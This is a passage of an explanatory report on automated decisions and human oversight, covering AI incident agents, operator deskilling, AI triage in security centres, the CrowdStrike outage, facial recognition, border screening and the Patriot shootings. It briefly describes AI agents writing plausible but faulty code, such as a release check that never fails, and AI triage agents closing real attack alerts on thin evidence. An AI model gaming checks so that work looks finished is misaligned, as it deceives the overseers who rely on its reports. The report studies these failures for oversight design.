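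Other answers in the survey show how easily such data can be misread. About three quarters of respondents who monitored their systems had encountered problems in live use, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring probably revealed the extra problems rather than caused them, or teams that had already been in trouble set it up. Comparing skilled and unskilled teams has the same weakness. Skill will seem to do harm if companies put their best engineers on their most troublesome systems, and it will seem more helpful than it is if the best engineers go to companies with the best tools.

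### A fair test of skill

People do most of the diagnosing, but that does not prove that their skill improves the outcome. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign the same kinds of fault to experienced engineers, newcomers with identical tools, an AI agent working alone, and engineers working with the agent. They would record whether each found the true cause, how long the harm continued, how many repairs were wrong, and whether the fault came back.

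Suppose newcomers find the true cause of 60 percent of faults and experienced engineers find 75 percent. Researchers would need about 120 faults per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, using the same one-sided 5 percent test as for the bank's documents. With one real fault a month, the bank would need 20 years to compare just these two groups.

The faults would therefore have to be staged or replayed from past incidents. Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults, including several at once, and measuring the manual effort needed to get from an alert to a useful response. In a replay, practitioners can't phone the supplier or ask a colleague who remembers last year's outage, so it would probably understate the value of knowing the context.

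### The case for handing the work to agents

AI agents have become good at diagnosing faults. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 90 faults in online services made up of many small programs that call one another. The models received measurements, logs, call records and the time of the trouble, and had to name the faulty component. In the best run, GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, named the right component first in 88.9 percent of cases. Each case took less than five minutes and cost about 26 cents. The best statistical method named the right component first in 38.9 percent of cases, and random guessing did so in 5.5 percent.

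The study also weakens one argument for human expertise. Five published agents follow investigation steps that their designers partly or wholly fixed in advance. Averaged over up to three mid-priced models, these agents were right in 16 to 53 percent of cases. Three simpler set-ups that prescribed none of the model's steps were right in 65 to 77 percent. In one case, an inventory service had stopped accepting calls but raised no errors of its own. An agent with fixed procedures followed one that doesn't include checking the logs, and named the shopping-cart service as the cause because its calls were failing. Agents that were free to search found log lines about refused connections and correctly named the inventory service.

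Better models are also more consistent. Bi and colleagues ran the same cases three times. The weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, got between 32 and 36 percent of cases right in some runs and wrong in others, compared with 7 to 8 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Some organisations let agents carry out the repair as well. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that maintain a large cloud provider's network. One classifies the incident, another plans a repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and reverses the repair if it failed. Malik, who works at Microsoft Azure Networking, reports that the agents resolve over 90 percent of well-understood types of incident without people, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5 percent of repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. The agents start by giving advice and gain authority over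 a type of incident as their record improves. If their failure rate for that type rises too far, the system automatically reduces their authority.

An advocate of automation can use these results to answer most of the claims about what people add. The engineer knows about the partner website only because someone mentioned it in a meeting, and the bank could give the agent the minutes. The agents that Bi and colleagues tested diagnosed most of the faults without any earlier incidents from the same systems to learn from. People can set priorities in advance and let software apply them. People also get tired, change jobs and take days over repairs, and their checks can add errors, as when radiologists changed correct mammogram ratings. On this view, the bank needs a few people to set goals and answer for the results, and agents can do the rest.

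### What the trials left to people

The 90 faults were easier than many real ones. Engineers and researchers had staged them, and Bi and colleagues had screened out 194 of 542 cases, including those with several faults at once and those where no evidence of the fault was visible in the data. Anthropic's three overlapping bugs of August 2025 would not have passed this screening. The agents also only had to name the faulty component, whereas the bank needs to know what is wrong with it and what to do.

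Malik's 90 percent resolution rate covers only well-understood incidents, and the paper does not report how many of these there were or what share of all incidents they made up. If they made up 60 percent, the agents would resolve just over half of all incidents, and engineers would still have to handle the rest. The agents' instructions also came from people, because the system records how engineers resolve incidents and turns the patterns into step-by-step plans.

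Automatic repair also suits networks, because software can check within minutes whether traffic flows again. An agent at the bank could restore the missing question in the phone app and confirm that the answers arrive, but if it retrained the loan model, it could not confirm for a year that the new prices were right.

*Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal* (2026), whose full title includes the words "No Human Required", describes an agent that investigates and repairs faults in Elasticsearch, a search database. The paper reports 300 successful runs, which would take about 25 hours at the agent's rate of one run every five minutes. Old data on the host computer caused an 18-hour outage, and none of the software's earlier versions could inspect that computer. The designers had to decide to give the agent, which is the fourth version, that access.

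*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates real incidents in the machine learning systems Meta uses to rank and recommend content. The agent found the exact cause in 45 percent of scored investigations and pointed in a useful direction in 60 percent. Half of its investigations finished within about 15 minutes. The results depended on the type of fault.

| Cause of the incident | Exact cause found | Useful direction |
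|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% |
| New or faulty code | 40% | 54% |
| Publishing and updating models | 38% | 46% |
| Experiments on users | 25% | 36% |

The agent did worse on model updates and experiments partly because it lacked records linking a particular model version or experiment to its effects. Engineers could supply those records, so the gap may shrink. Ghosh and colleagues took the correct answers from reviews engineers completed afterwards, so the figures do not show how an engineer would have done in the same 15 minutes.

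The Meta study also contains the most direct evidence that expertise improves results. Where specialists had written diagnostic procedures for their own services, incidents handled with the agent took about 52 percent less time from detection to limiting the harm (95 percent interval 46 to 58). The reduction was between zero and 10 percent where nobody had written such procedures. Meta did not assign the procedures at random, so the teams that wrote them may also have had more repetitive faults, better records or more staff.

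This seems to conflict with the poor results of the expert-designed agents that Bi and colleagues tested, but those agents had to make some calls at fixed points, whatever they had found. Meta's agent starts from a specialist's procedure and can depart from it when the evidence points elsewhere. Expertise may be most useful to an agent as advice it can set aside, which Bi and colleagues suggest testing. In a controlled comparison at Meta, the same Claude model scored about 30 percent on exact causes with the surrounding system, 11 percentage points higher than without it (95 percent interval 3 to 20). That system also included past incidents and checks on evidence, so we cannot attribute the gain to the expert procedures alone.

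People at Meta still choose and carry out repairs, and the agent has no tools for changing live systems. People also approve every change to its procedures. The software proposed about 30 new procedures, and the responsible engineers approved 90 percent of those that reached them after passing automatic tests. As with loan officers, a high approval rate could mean good proposals or careless review.

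Changing the code of a machine learning system is harder for agents than finding a faulty component. *MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 212 tasks based on 31 public projects, covering data pipelines, training, monitoring and other parts of the work. The best of six agents fully solved 31.2 percent of the tasks, though its code passed 68.7 percent of the individual tests. A partial solution can be dangerous because it looks finished. To make sure that their tests could catch this, the researchers wrote plausible but faulty solutions, such as a release check that never fails. If an agent wrote such a check for the bank, the dashboard would stay green even when the model was failing.

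In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), 40.6 percent of the developers surveyed wanted help with the first phase of an incident, such as identifying the affected services and the recent changes that might have caused it. But they insisted on human approval before any change to a live system. One doubted that an agent would have "enough background/historical context" to decide correctly. These are preferences rather than measurements, and Malik's network agents already change live systems without human approval. The developers' caution makes more sense for a repair that nobody can quickly check or undo.

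### How unused skills fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a lasting problem with having people oversee automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then spends most of the time watching, gets little practice, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

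Suppose the bank has 12 real faults a year and four engineers who take turns on call, so each engineer handles about three. If the bank buys an agent that resolves 90 percent of the faults, each engineer will handle about one every three years. That fault will also tend to be hard, because the agent will have resolved the easy ones on which engineers used to learn.

The best-known recent evidence that people lose skill in this way comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors performed without the software once they had become used to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of such deskilling in medicine and found only this study.

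A retrospective study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

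The study measured something that matters to patients, but it could not establish that the software caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the centres did not introduce the software at random, and that the season, the mix of patients or a wider trend could explain some of the change. For example, if doctors used the software for the patients who seemed most likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced the software would have helped. The interval is also about as wide as one calculated by treating all 1,443 procedures as independent. If a few of the 19 doctors account for most of the fall, the result is less certain than the interval suggests.

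The software's benefits are also uncertain. Randomised trials found that it raises detection, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on this. If the software helps little and doctors become worse at working without it, patients are worse off overall.

AI might also help beginners acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with detection software to doctors trained conventionally, and reported better results for the first group once they worked independently. The study covered only six doctors. Its result is compatible with the Polish one, because a beginner can learn from seeing what the software marks, while an expert may start to search less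 carefully. Engineers who trace faults use different skills from doctors who spot growths, so the size of any loss of skill may differ.

### Keeping people able to take over

An organisation doesn't have to preserve every skill that software replaces. The bank's engineers can forget how to calculate a stability index by hand, but the bank still needs people who can set goals, judge whether an agent's diagnosis makes sense, and run the fallback if the agent fails or is causing the problem.

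New engineers usually learn by shadowing an experienced colleague on call, as at the advertising company in the Shankar interviews. Shadowing teaches less once an agent resolves the simple incidents before anyone looks at them. The bank could instead have newcomers diagnose a resolved incident in writing before they open the agent's report. This would give them practice and immediate feedback without making customers wait.

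Experienced staff also need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. The bank could run a monthly drill for each engineer, with the agent turned off and a hidden fault introduced into a copy of the system, such as a file with yearly incomes in place of monthly ones. Four engineers would complete 48 drills a year. Several banks that pooled their results could, within a year or two, reach the 240 faults needed to compare experienced engineers and newcomers fairly. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so the drills should vary and teach a general way of investigating.

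After people leave, written records preserve some of what they knew, and AI agents can help write those records. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, tested this at Amazon Web Services with eight engineers and 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. The agent read a runbook, which is a set of instructions for handling incidents, and posted a first assessment of each incident, typically within 36 seconds. In the second half of the trial, it also compared its assessment with what the engineers had done and proposed changes to the runbook, which the engineers could accept or reject.

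The runbook grew from about 61,000 to 76,000 words in the first eight weeks, but it did not become noticeably better organised, and by a rough measure its text became slightly less specific. The weekly average time to close an automatic alert ranged from less than a day to nearly 13 days. Without a comparison group, D'Antonio and Xie could not tell whether the agent had shortened this time. A longer runbook can slow down an engineer who has to search it at night. The agent could work only from what the engineers had recorded. If nobody writes down why the bank's alert threshold is 4.2 percent, an agent will not find the reason even if it reads every ticket.

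Finally, enough people have to be available at the same time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that the teams who review the activity of AI agents are small compared with the amount of it, and that companies cannot enlarge them quickly in an incident. It recommends measuring how long people take to review and fix a problem after a monitor correctly flags it. Suppose the bank's agents normally produce 40 flags a day, which two engineers divide between them. At 15 minutes per flag, each engineer has five hours of work. If a faulty update produces 400 flags in one morning, they need more than six working days to get through them. The bank therefore needs either trained staff it can call in from other work or a rule that pauses the agents when the queue gets too long.

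## Automated decisions in computer network defence

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), these centres process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and hardly any turn out to be real break-ins. Analysts triage the alerts, either closing each one or passing it on for deeper investigation. A closed alert may never be looked at again.

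Attacks are so rare that most alerts are false even when the detector is accurate, as with the bank's 200 daily checks. But network defence differs from monitoring a loan model in two ways. Attackers change their behaviour once a detector starts to catch them, whereas changes such as rising rents are not attempts to fool the bank. Mistakes in either direction can also do damage within minutes. An intruder may copy files while an analyst is still reading the alert, but a hospital that cuts off the wrong server may lose access to its patients' records.

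### How software ranks alerts and acts on them

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a typical design in a simulated company. Detectors turn raw events into signals, such as a login from an unknown device. The software then combines the signals about one person, account or machine into a risk between 0 and 1. If the current risk is r and a new signal has weight w, then

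new risk = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 give a risk of 0.7, which is enough for an alert. In the version Canale recommends, a rule that fires ten times a day gets half the weight of one that almost never fires.

Canale measured how many attacks each method found in a simulated company without exceeding ten false alarms a day, because analysts' attention is scarcer than computing power. Rules that match known attack patterns found 73 percent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Combining signals found 49 percent within the limit of ten. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks found within the limit fell by half. The simulation also overstates the method's performance, because it logs every system and links the records perfectly. On one set of real login records, Canale's methods found staged attacks within the limit only once.

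Other software acts on the alerts by blocking traffic, locking an account or isolating a machine from the network. In July 2026, the security company Blackpoint Cyber launched an agent that automatically contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

### What false alarms do to analysts

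*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security staff. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The paper also reports interviews with 21 people from seven centres, who distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers". In a benign trigger, the detector correctly reports something that the organisation has chosen to accept, such as an outdated version of Java that an old system still needs. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A more accurate detector would not remove these alarms, because they are already correct, so someone has to specify what the organisation accepts.

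In a 2021 survey of 2,303 security staff, cited by Yang, Iyer and Wang (2024), 51 percent felt that alerts overwhelmed their team. But Alahmadi and colleagues mention an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which security staff did not consider false positives a significant problem. None of these studies measured how many attacks tired analysts miss.

In 2013, attackers installed software at the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A detection tool that Target had bought months earlier for $1.6 million raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that switching off such functions is not unusual, because most centres have learned from false alarms to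 distrust automatic responses.

Analysts' judgments are also hard to hand over to software. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of a security centre on real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83 percent correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. *CORTEX* (2025) describes how some triage software learns by imitating analysts' past decisions. Such software can copy a correct verdict without the reason for it, so it is hard to tell when the verdict has gone out of date.

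### What happens when AI does the triage

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave AI agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them from an attack. Five common agent designs missed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts. The agents often searched for related activity, found nothing and took this as evidence that the alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse, and in one design it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

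The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18 percent of all alerts to analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The test is therefore good evidence of how agents go wrong, but weaker evidence that the new design would do well in a more varied queue.

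Canale found a similar problem in simulation. A language model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but also closed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Results improved when a fixed policy limited the model's authority, so that the highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts. In three simulated runs, the model closed none of the 25 attacks the policy left to it, but in three new runs it closed four.

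Field evidence is scarcer. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university's security centre and built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts reports but cannot change any system. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts of their own choosing. They kept at least part of its text in 91 percent of cases, but its verdict in only 67 percent. The three who used it most said it saved them time. The researchers estimated the saving at 30 to 50 percent, but they had no measured times for manual work to compare with.

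The disagreements show that the assistant lacked some of the analysts' knowledge of the network. It was undecided about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one rule, which flags a kind of connection that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool that could look it up. The university could write it down for the assistant, just as the bank could give its agent the minutes of meetings. However, the analysts could also have been wrong, since nobody independently checked whether the 26 alerts were harmless.

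Analysts may also stop checking automated decisions. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports a 550 percent gain in efficiency from an agent that Microsoft built to sort suspicious emails. Analysts stayed just as careful with emails that the agent labelled malicious, but agreed much more readily than the control group when it labelled an email harmless. The study concludes that the agent should close the emails it labels harmless itself, since human review of them adds little. This is reasonable if the agent rarely misses an attack, which the centre would have to keep checking by reviewing a random sample of the closed emails.

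For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security staff at 17 organisations, all with experience of language models. Of five risks presented to them, the staff rated relying too much on the model highest. One manager described how people skip the review once because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making the decisions without anyone having chosen this. A head of security said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." These are opinions rather than measured error rates, but they fit the results of the email trial.

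Some interviewees thought only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes, but less experienced people may gain the most from its help. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. With a language model's help, participants raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer network intrusions. They also showed signs of learning when they went back to working alone.

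### When to isolate a machine without asking

Suppose a hospital's software estimates that a machine is under attack with probability p. The hospital can isolate the machine immediately or wait for an analyst. If there is an attack, waiting costs D, the extra damage done before the analyst acts. If there is none, isolating the machine costs W in lost work. The average cost of waiting is p × D, and the average cost of isolating is (1 − p) × W. Isolating is therefore cheaper when

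p > W / (W + D)

If D is $200,000 and wrongly isolating a laptop costs $2,000, the hospital should isolate the laptop whenever the probability of an attack is above about 1 percent. For a server that holds patients' records, where wrongly isolating it costs $500,000, the threshold is about 71 percent. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) uses a fuller version of this calculation, with a separate cost for each of the four combinations of attack or no attack and action or no action.

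The rule explains a disagreement among the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed. One analyst thought automatic responses were too risky. Another said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A manager worried about software that isolates a critical server or blocks a business partner. They could all be right, because W is very different for an account and a server.

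D depends on how quickly an analyst would respond, so the right threshold also depends on who is on duty.

| When an analyst reads the alert | Cost of delay (D) | Isolate the laptop above | Isolate the server above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within minutes | $20,000 | 9% | 96% |
| Within the hour | $200,000 | 1% | 71% |
| The next morning | $2 million | 0.1% | 20% |

A hospital with nobody on duty at night should therefore let software do more at night than during the day. It can also look for a milder response. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) assumes that restricting a machine's outside connections does half as much harm as shutting it down. If restricting connections also halved W for the hospital's server and stopped the attack equally well, the threshold would fall from 71 to 56 percent.

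The rule assumes that the analyst is right. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who are only 90 percent accurate. Moving from minimal to full review cuts the rate of false alarms that lead to action from 12.6 to 0.7 percent, but also cuts the share of attacks detected from 97.1 to 88.5 percent. If the hospital's analysts dismiss one attack in ten, and each dismissed attack costs a further $2 million, waiting costs $400,000 on average instead of $200,000, and the server's threshold falls to 56 percent.

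Even when the rule works as intended, it produces many wrongful isolations. If 50 laptops a day each have a 2 percent chance of being under attack, the hospital isolates all 50 and is wrong about 49 of them on average. Those mistakes cost $98,000, while the isolations prevent $200,000 of damage. But the 49 people who lose a day's work see only the mistakes, and their complaints might persuade the hospital to switch the function off, as Target did.

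### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on an accurate p, but p is often badly calibrated because test data contain a much larger share of attacks than real queues. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent recognised 97.1 percent of 475 real incidents and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 false ones. The paper gives 85 to 90 percent as the typical detection rate for experienced analysts, though they did not work on the same cases. Of the alerts the agent escalated, 84 percent were real. With the same error rates in a queue where one alert in 1,000 is real, only about 0.4 percent would be. A hospital that used 84 percent as p would isolate even the server. At 0.4 percent, it should not isolate even a laptop, because isolating it would cost about $2,000 on average and waiting about $730.

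Checking the calibration takes a lot of data. If a hospital investigates 1,000 alerts, each with an estimated 1 percent probability of being an attack, and finds ten attacks, the true rate could still be between about 0.5 and 1.8 percent. That range includes the laptop's threshold, so the hospital would not know whether to isolate the laptop.

An opponent can also change the probabilities. When attackers learn to look harmless, they cause concept drift deliberately, and the score stays low while the danger rises. They might also try to make a healthy server look infected so that the hospital shuts it down. Past data cannot give the probability of either tactic, because it depends on what the attackers decide to do next. Canale's complete system found about 60 percent of the simulated attacks, but only 17 percent when they were of types it had not been tuned on. Those attacks were merely unfamiliar,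 and a determined opponent could be harder to catch.

Hospitals therefore need safeguards that do not depend on the score. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends fixed rules, such as barring software from ever acting against addresses on a protected list and requiring approval before it contains a medium-risk event. Staff can read such rules and test them at their limits. Analysts should also investigate some low-scoring alerts at random, since an attacker who has learned to get low scores will appear only among those alerts.

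The rule also treats each machine separately. A nurse whose laptop is offline can borrow another, but not if the same mistake has isolated every laptop on the ward. The hospital could limit the software to, say, 20 isolations an hour unless a person approves more. The limit would have to be easy to lift, because a real attack can also hit many machines at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

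The worst known case of security software disabling many machines at once began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike released an update to Falcon, its software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows computers began to crash and restart repeatedly. The outage, which was not caused by a failure of a machine learning model, affected airlines, banks and hospitals, among others.

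CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the update as a set of behavioural rules, separate from the company's AI models. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input from beyond the end of the list, in memory it was not allowed to read, and Windows crashed.

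Several checks missed the error. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field. The program that validated new rules assumed that 21 inputs would be available. Earlier updates of the same type had worked, which made this one look routine.

CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages, but it did not do so with this update. A computer crashed the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of notification, so a trial on a small group would probably have revealed the fault quickly. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled about 80,000 instead of more than 8 million. Ten days after the release, about 99 percent of the affected software was back online.

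Security companies have good reason to release updates quickly, because customers remain exposed while they wait. Delay is very harmful when an update blocks an attack that is already spreading, and it may then be right to skip some stages. The CrowdStrike update was meant to gather data on techniques that attackers might be using, so a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. The company now also lets customers choose when and where they receive such updates. A hospital can try them on a few office computers before the systems that hold its patient records.

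## Automated decisions in policing, border control and war

When police forces, border agencies and armies act on a wrong output from an automated system, they may detain or kill an innocent person, and they cannot undo either. The evidence behind the output, such as a watchlist or an intelligence file, is usually secret, so the person affected rarely gets a chance to point out an error beforehand. The staff who handle the output may be the only people who can stop a mistake before it causes harm.

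| Output | What turns it into action | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A camera system matches a passer-by with a face on a watchlist | An officer stops the person | The officer compares the faces and checks the person's documents |
| A search ranks stored photographs by their likeness to a suspect | A detective gets an arrest warrant | The detective or the judge asks for other evidence |
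| Risk rules flag a travel application | An official refuses it | The official examines the whole file |
| Software proposes or ranks a target | A commander approves a strike | A reviewer, lawyer or commander rejects the target, or the crew aborts |

A person can make the final decision and still have little effect on the outcome. In 2017, Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Frequent agreement does not prove that the officers had stopped using their own judgement,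 since the tool may often have been right.

### False and true alerts in a crowd

In live facial recognition, a camera films people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the system that London's Metropolitan Police uses. At a match threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 percent of the people on the watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 other passers-by when the list held 10,000 faces, and for one in 60,000 when it held 1,000, because a shorter list gave each passer-by fewer chances to resemble someone.

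If 60,000 people walk past a camera and the watchlist has 10,000 faces, the police can expect about ten false alerts. The number of true alerts depends on how many people on the watchlist are in the crowd.

| Wanted people in the crowd | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 10 | 15% |
| 20 | about 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 89 | 10 | 90% |

An officer who has learned to trust the alerts at a station where many wanted people pass could be wrong to trust most of them at a family festival, even with the same software and settings.

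Results on the street have been better than this. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts and 962 arrests from more than 3 million faces scanned between September 2024 and September 2025. The force uses a stricter threshold of 0.64, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. Nobody can count those misses from street data, because the police don't know which wanted people walked past unrecognised.

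Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely, but the laboratory had also found that Black people were more likely to set off false alerts at thresholds below 0.6. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also affects how unequally false alerts are distributed between groups.

After a facial recognition alert, an officer is supposed to compare the two faces and decide whether to approach the person. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, who worked with young people to prevent knife crime, after a false match. They held him for at least 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identification. His identification was better evidence of who he was than the alert, but the officers still treated the alert as a reason to doubt him.

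### Arrests that began with a photo search

The best-documented wrongful arrests in the United States came from a different use of the technology, in which detectives search a database for faces resembling one in a photo or video. In 2018, a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a still from the security video through the software, which ranked an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams ninth among the possible matches. An examiner chose it as a lead. Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and who picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours.

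Two people had therefore confirmed the match, but neither had any evidence beyond his appearance. A line-up is a poor check on a face search because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million people, and one person in a million resembles the thief closely enough to fool a witness. The database then contains ten such people, and the search is designed to find them. A witness who picks one of them from a line-up of six has only confirmed the resemblance.

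In January 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after facial recognition matches. Police could have cleared most of them by ordinary means, such as checking an alibi or comparing fingerprints. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match and a line-up. They must first find independent evidence, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the crime scene. Telling detectives to look at the photographs more carefully would not have prevented Williams's wrongful arrest.

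### The European two-person rule

Remote biometric identification systems recognise people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will bar organisations from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose an officer wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and correctly confirms 90 percent of true ones. In the crowd with 20 wanted people, one officer would approve an average of 2 of the 10 false alerts and 16.2 of the 18 true ones. If a second, equally good officer judges independently and both must agree, they would approve an average of 0.4 false alerts and 14.6 true ones. Over 25 such crowds, the police would stop about 40 fewer innocent people than with one officer but miss about 40 more wanted ones.

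As with two loan officers, the benefit shrinks if both people make the same mistakes, which can happen even when they work separately from the same blurred image.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match can do the most harm in these fields. It also does not cover systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo.

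### Screening travellers before they leave home

Border agencies can refuse people long before they reach a border. The EU's European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), scheduled to start in late 2026, will screen visitors who do not need a visa. Applicants will fill in an online form, and software will compare their answers with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk rules. The rules can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation.

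If nothing matches, the software grants the authorisation without human review. If something matches, staff at a central office check whether the data belong to the applicant, and then officials in one member state decide. The ETIAS regulation forbids them to refuse anyone automatically because of a risk rule. They must assess each person individually, and applicants can appeal against a refusal.

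In theory, this puts people where the harm to a traveller is greatest, but officials see only the applications that the software flags, so they can find problems only in those. Suppose a rule flags young men from one city, and officials refuse 10 percent of them after a close look. If officials would also have refused 10 percent of other applicants after an equally close look, the rule is worthless, yet the records will show refusals only among the applicants it flagged. The agency could test the rule by mixing a random sample of unflagged applications with flagged ones and having officials examine them all without seeing the flags.

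From 2015, Britain's Home Office used software to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality, while officials made the decisions. Campaigners who challenged the tool in court argued that it created a feedback loop, because refusals raised a nationality's risk rating and so brought its applicants closer scrutiny. The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, before a court ruled on the argument.

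### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Air defence crews have far less time. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them by how they fly. It can fire by itself or wait for an operator. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. An American F-16 pilot later fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane, but nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed an American Navy pilot, Nathan White, after the system misclassified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

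The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The jet's identification transponder was probably not working, and the software's criteria for that type of missile were too broad. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what the object was. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access, and a minute was too short to make up for the missing information. The people who could have prevented the deaths were those who chose the criteria, checked the transponders and sent the battery into service without its radios.

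In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Army had designed this approach for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to the nine real attacks. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

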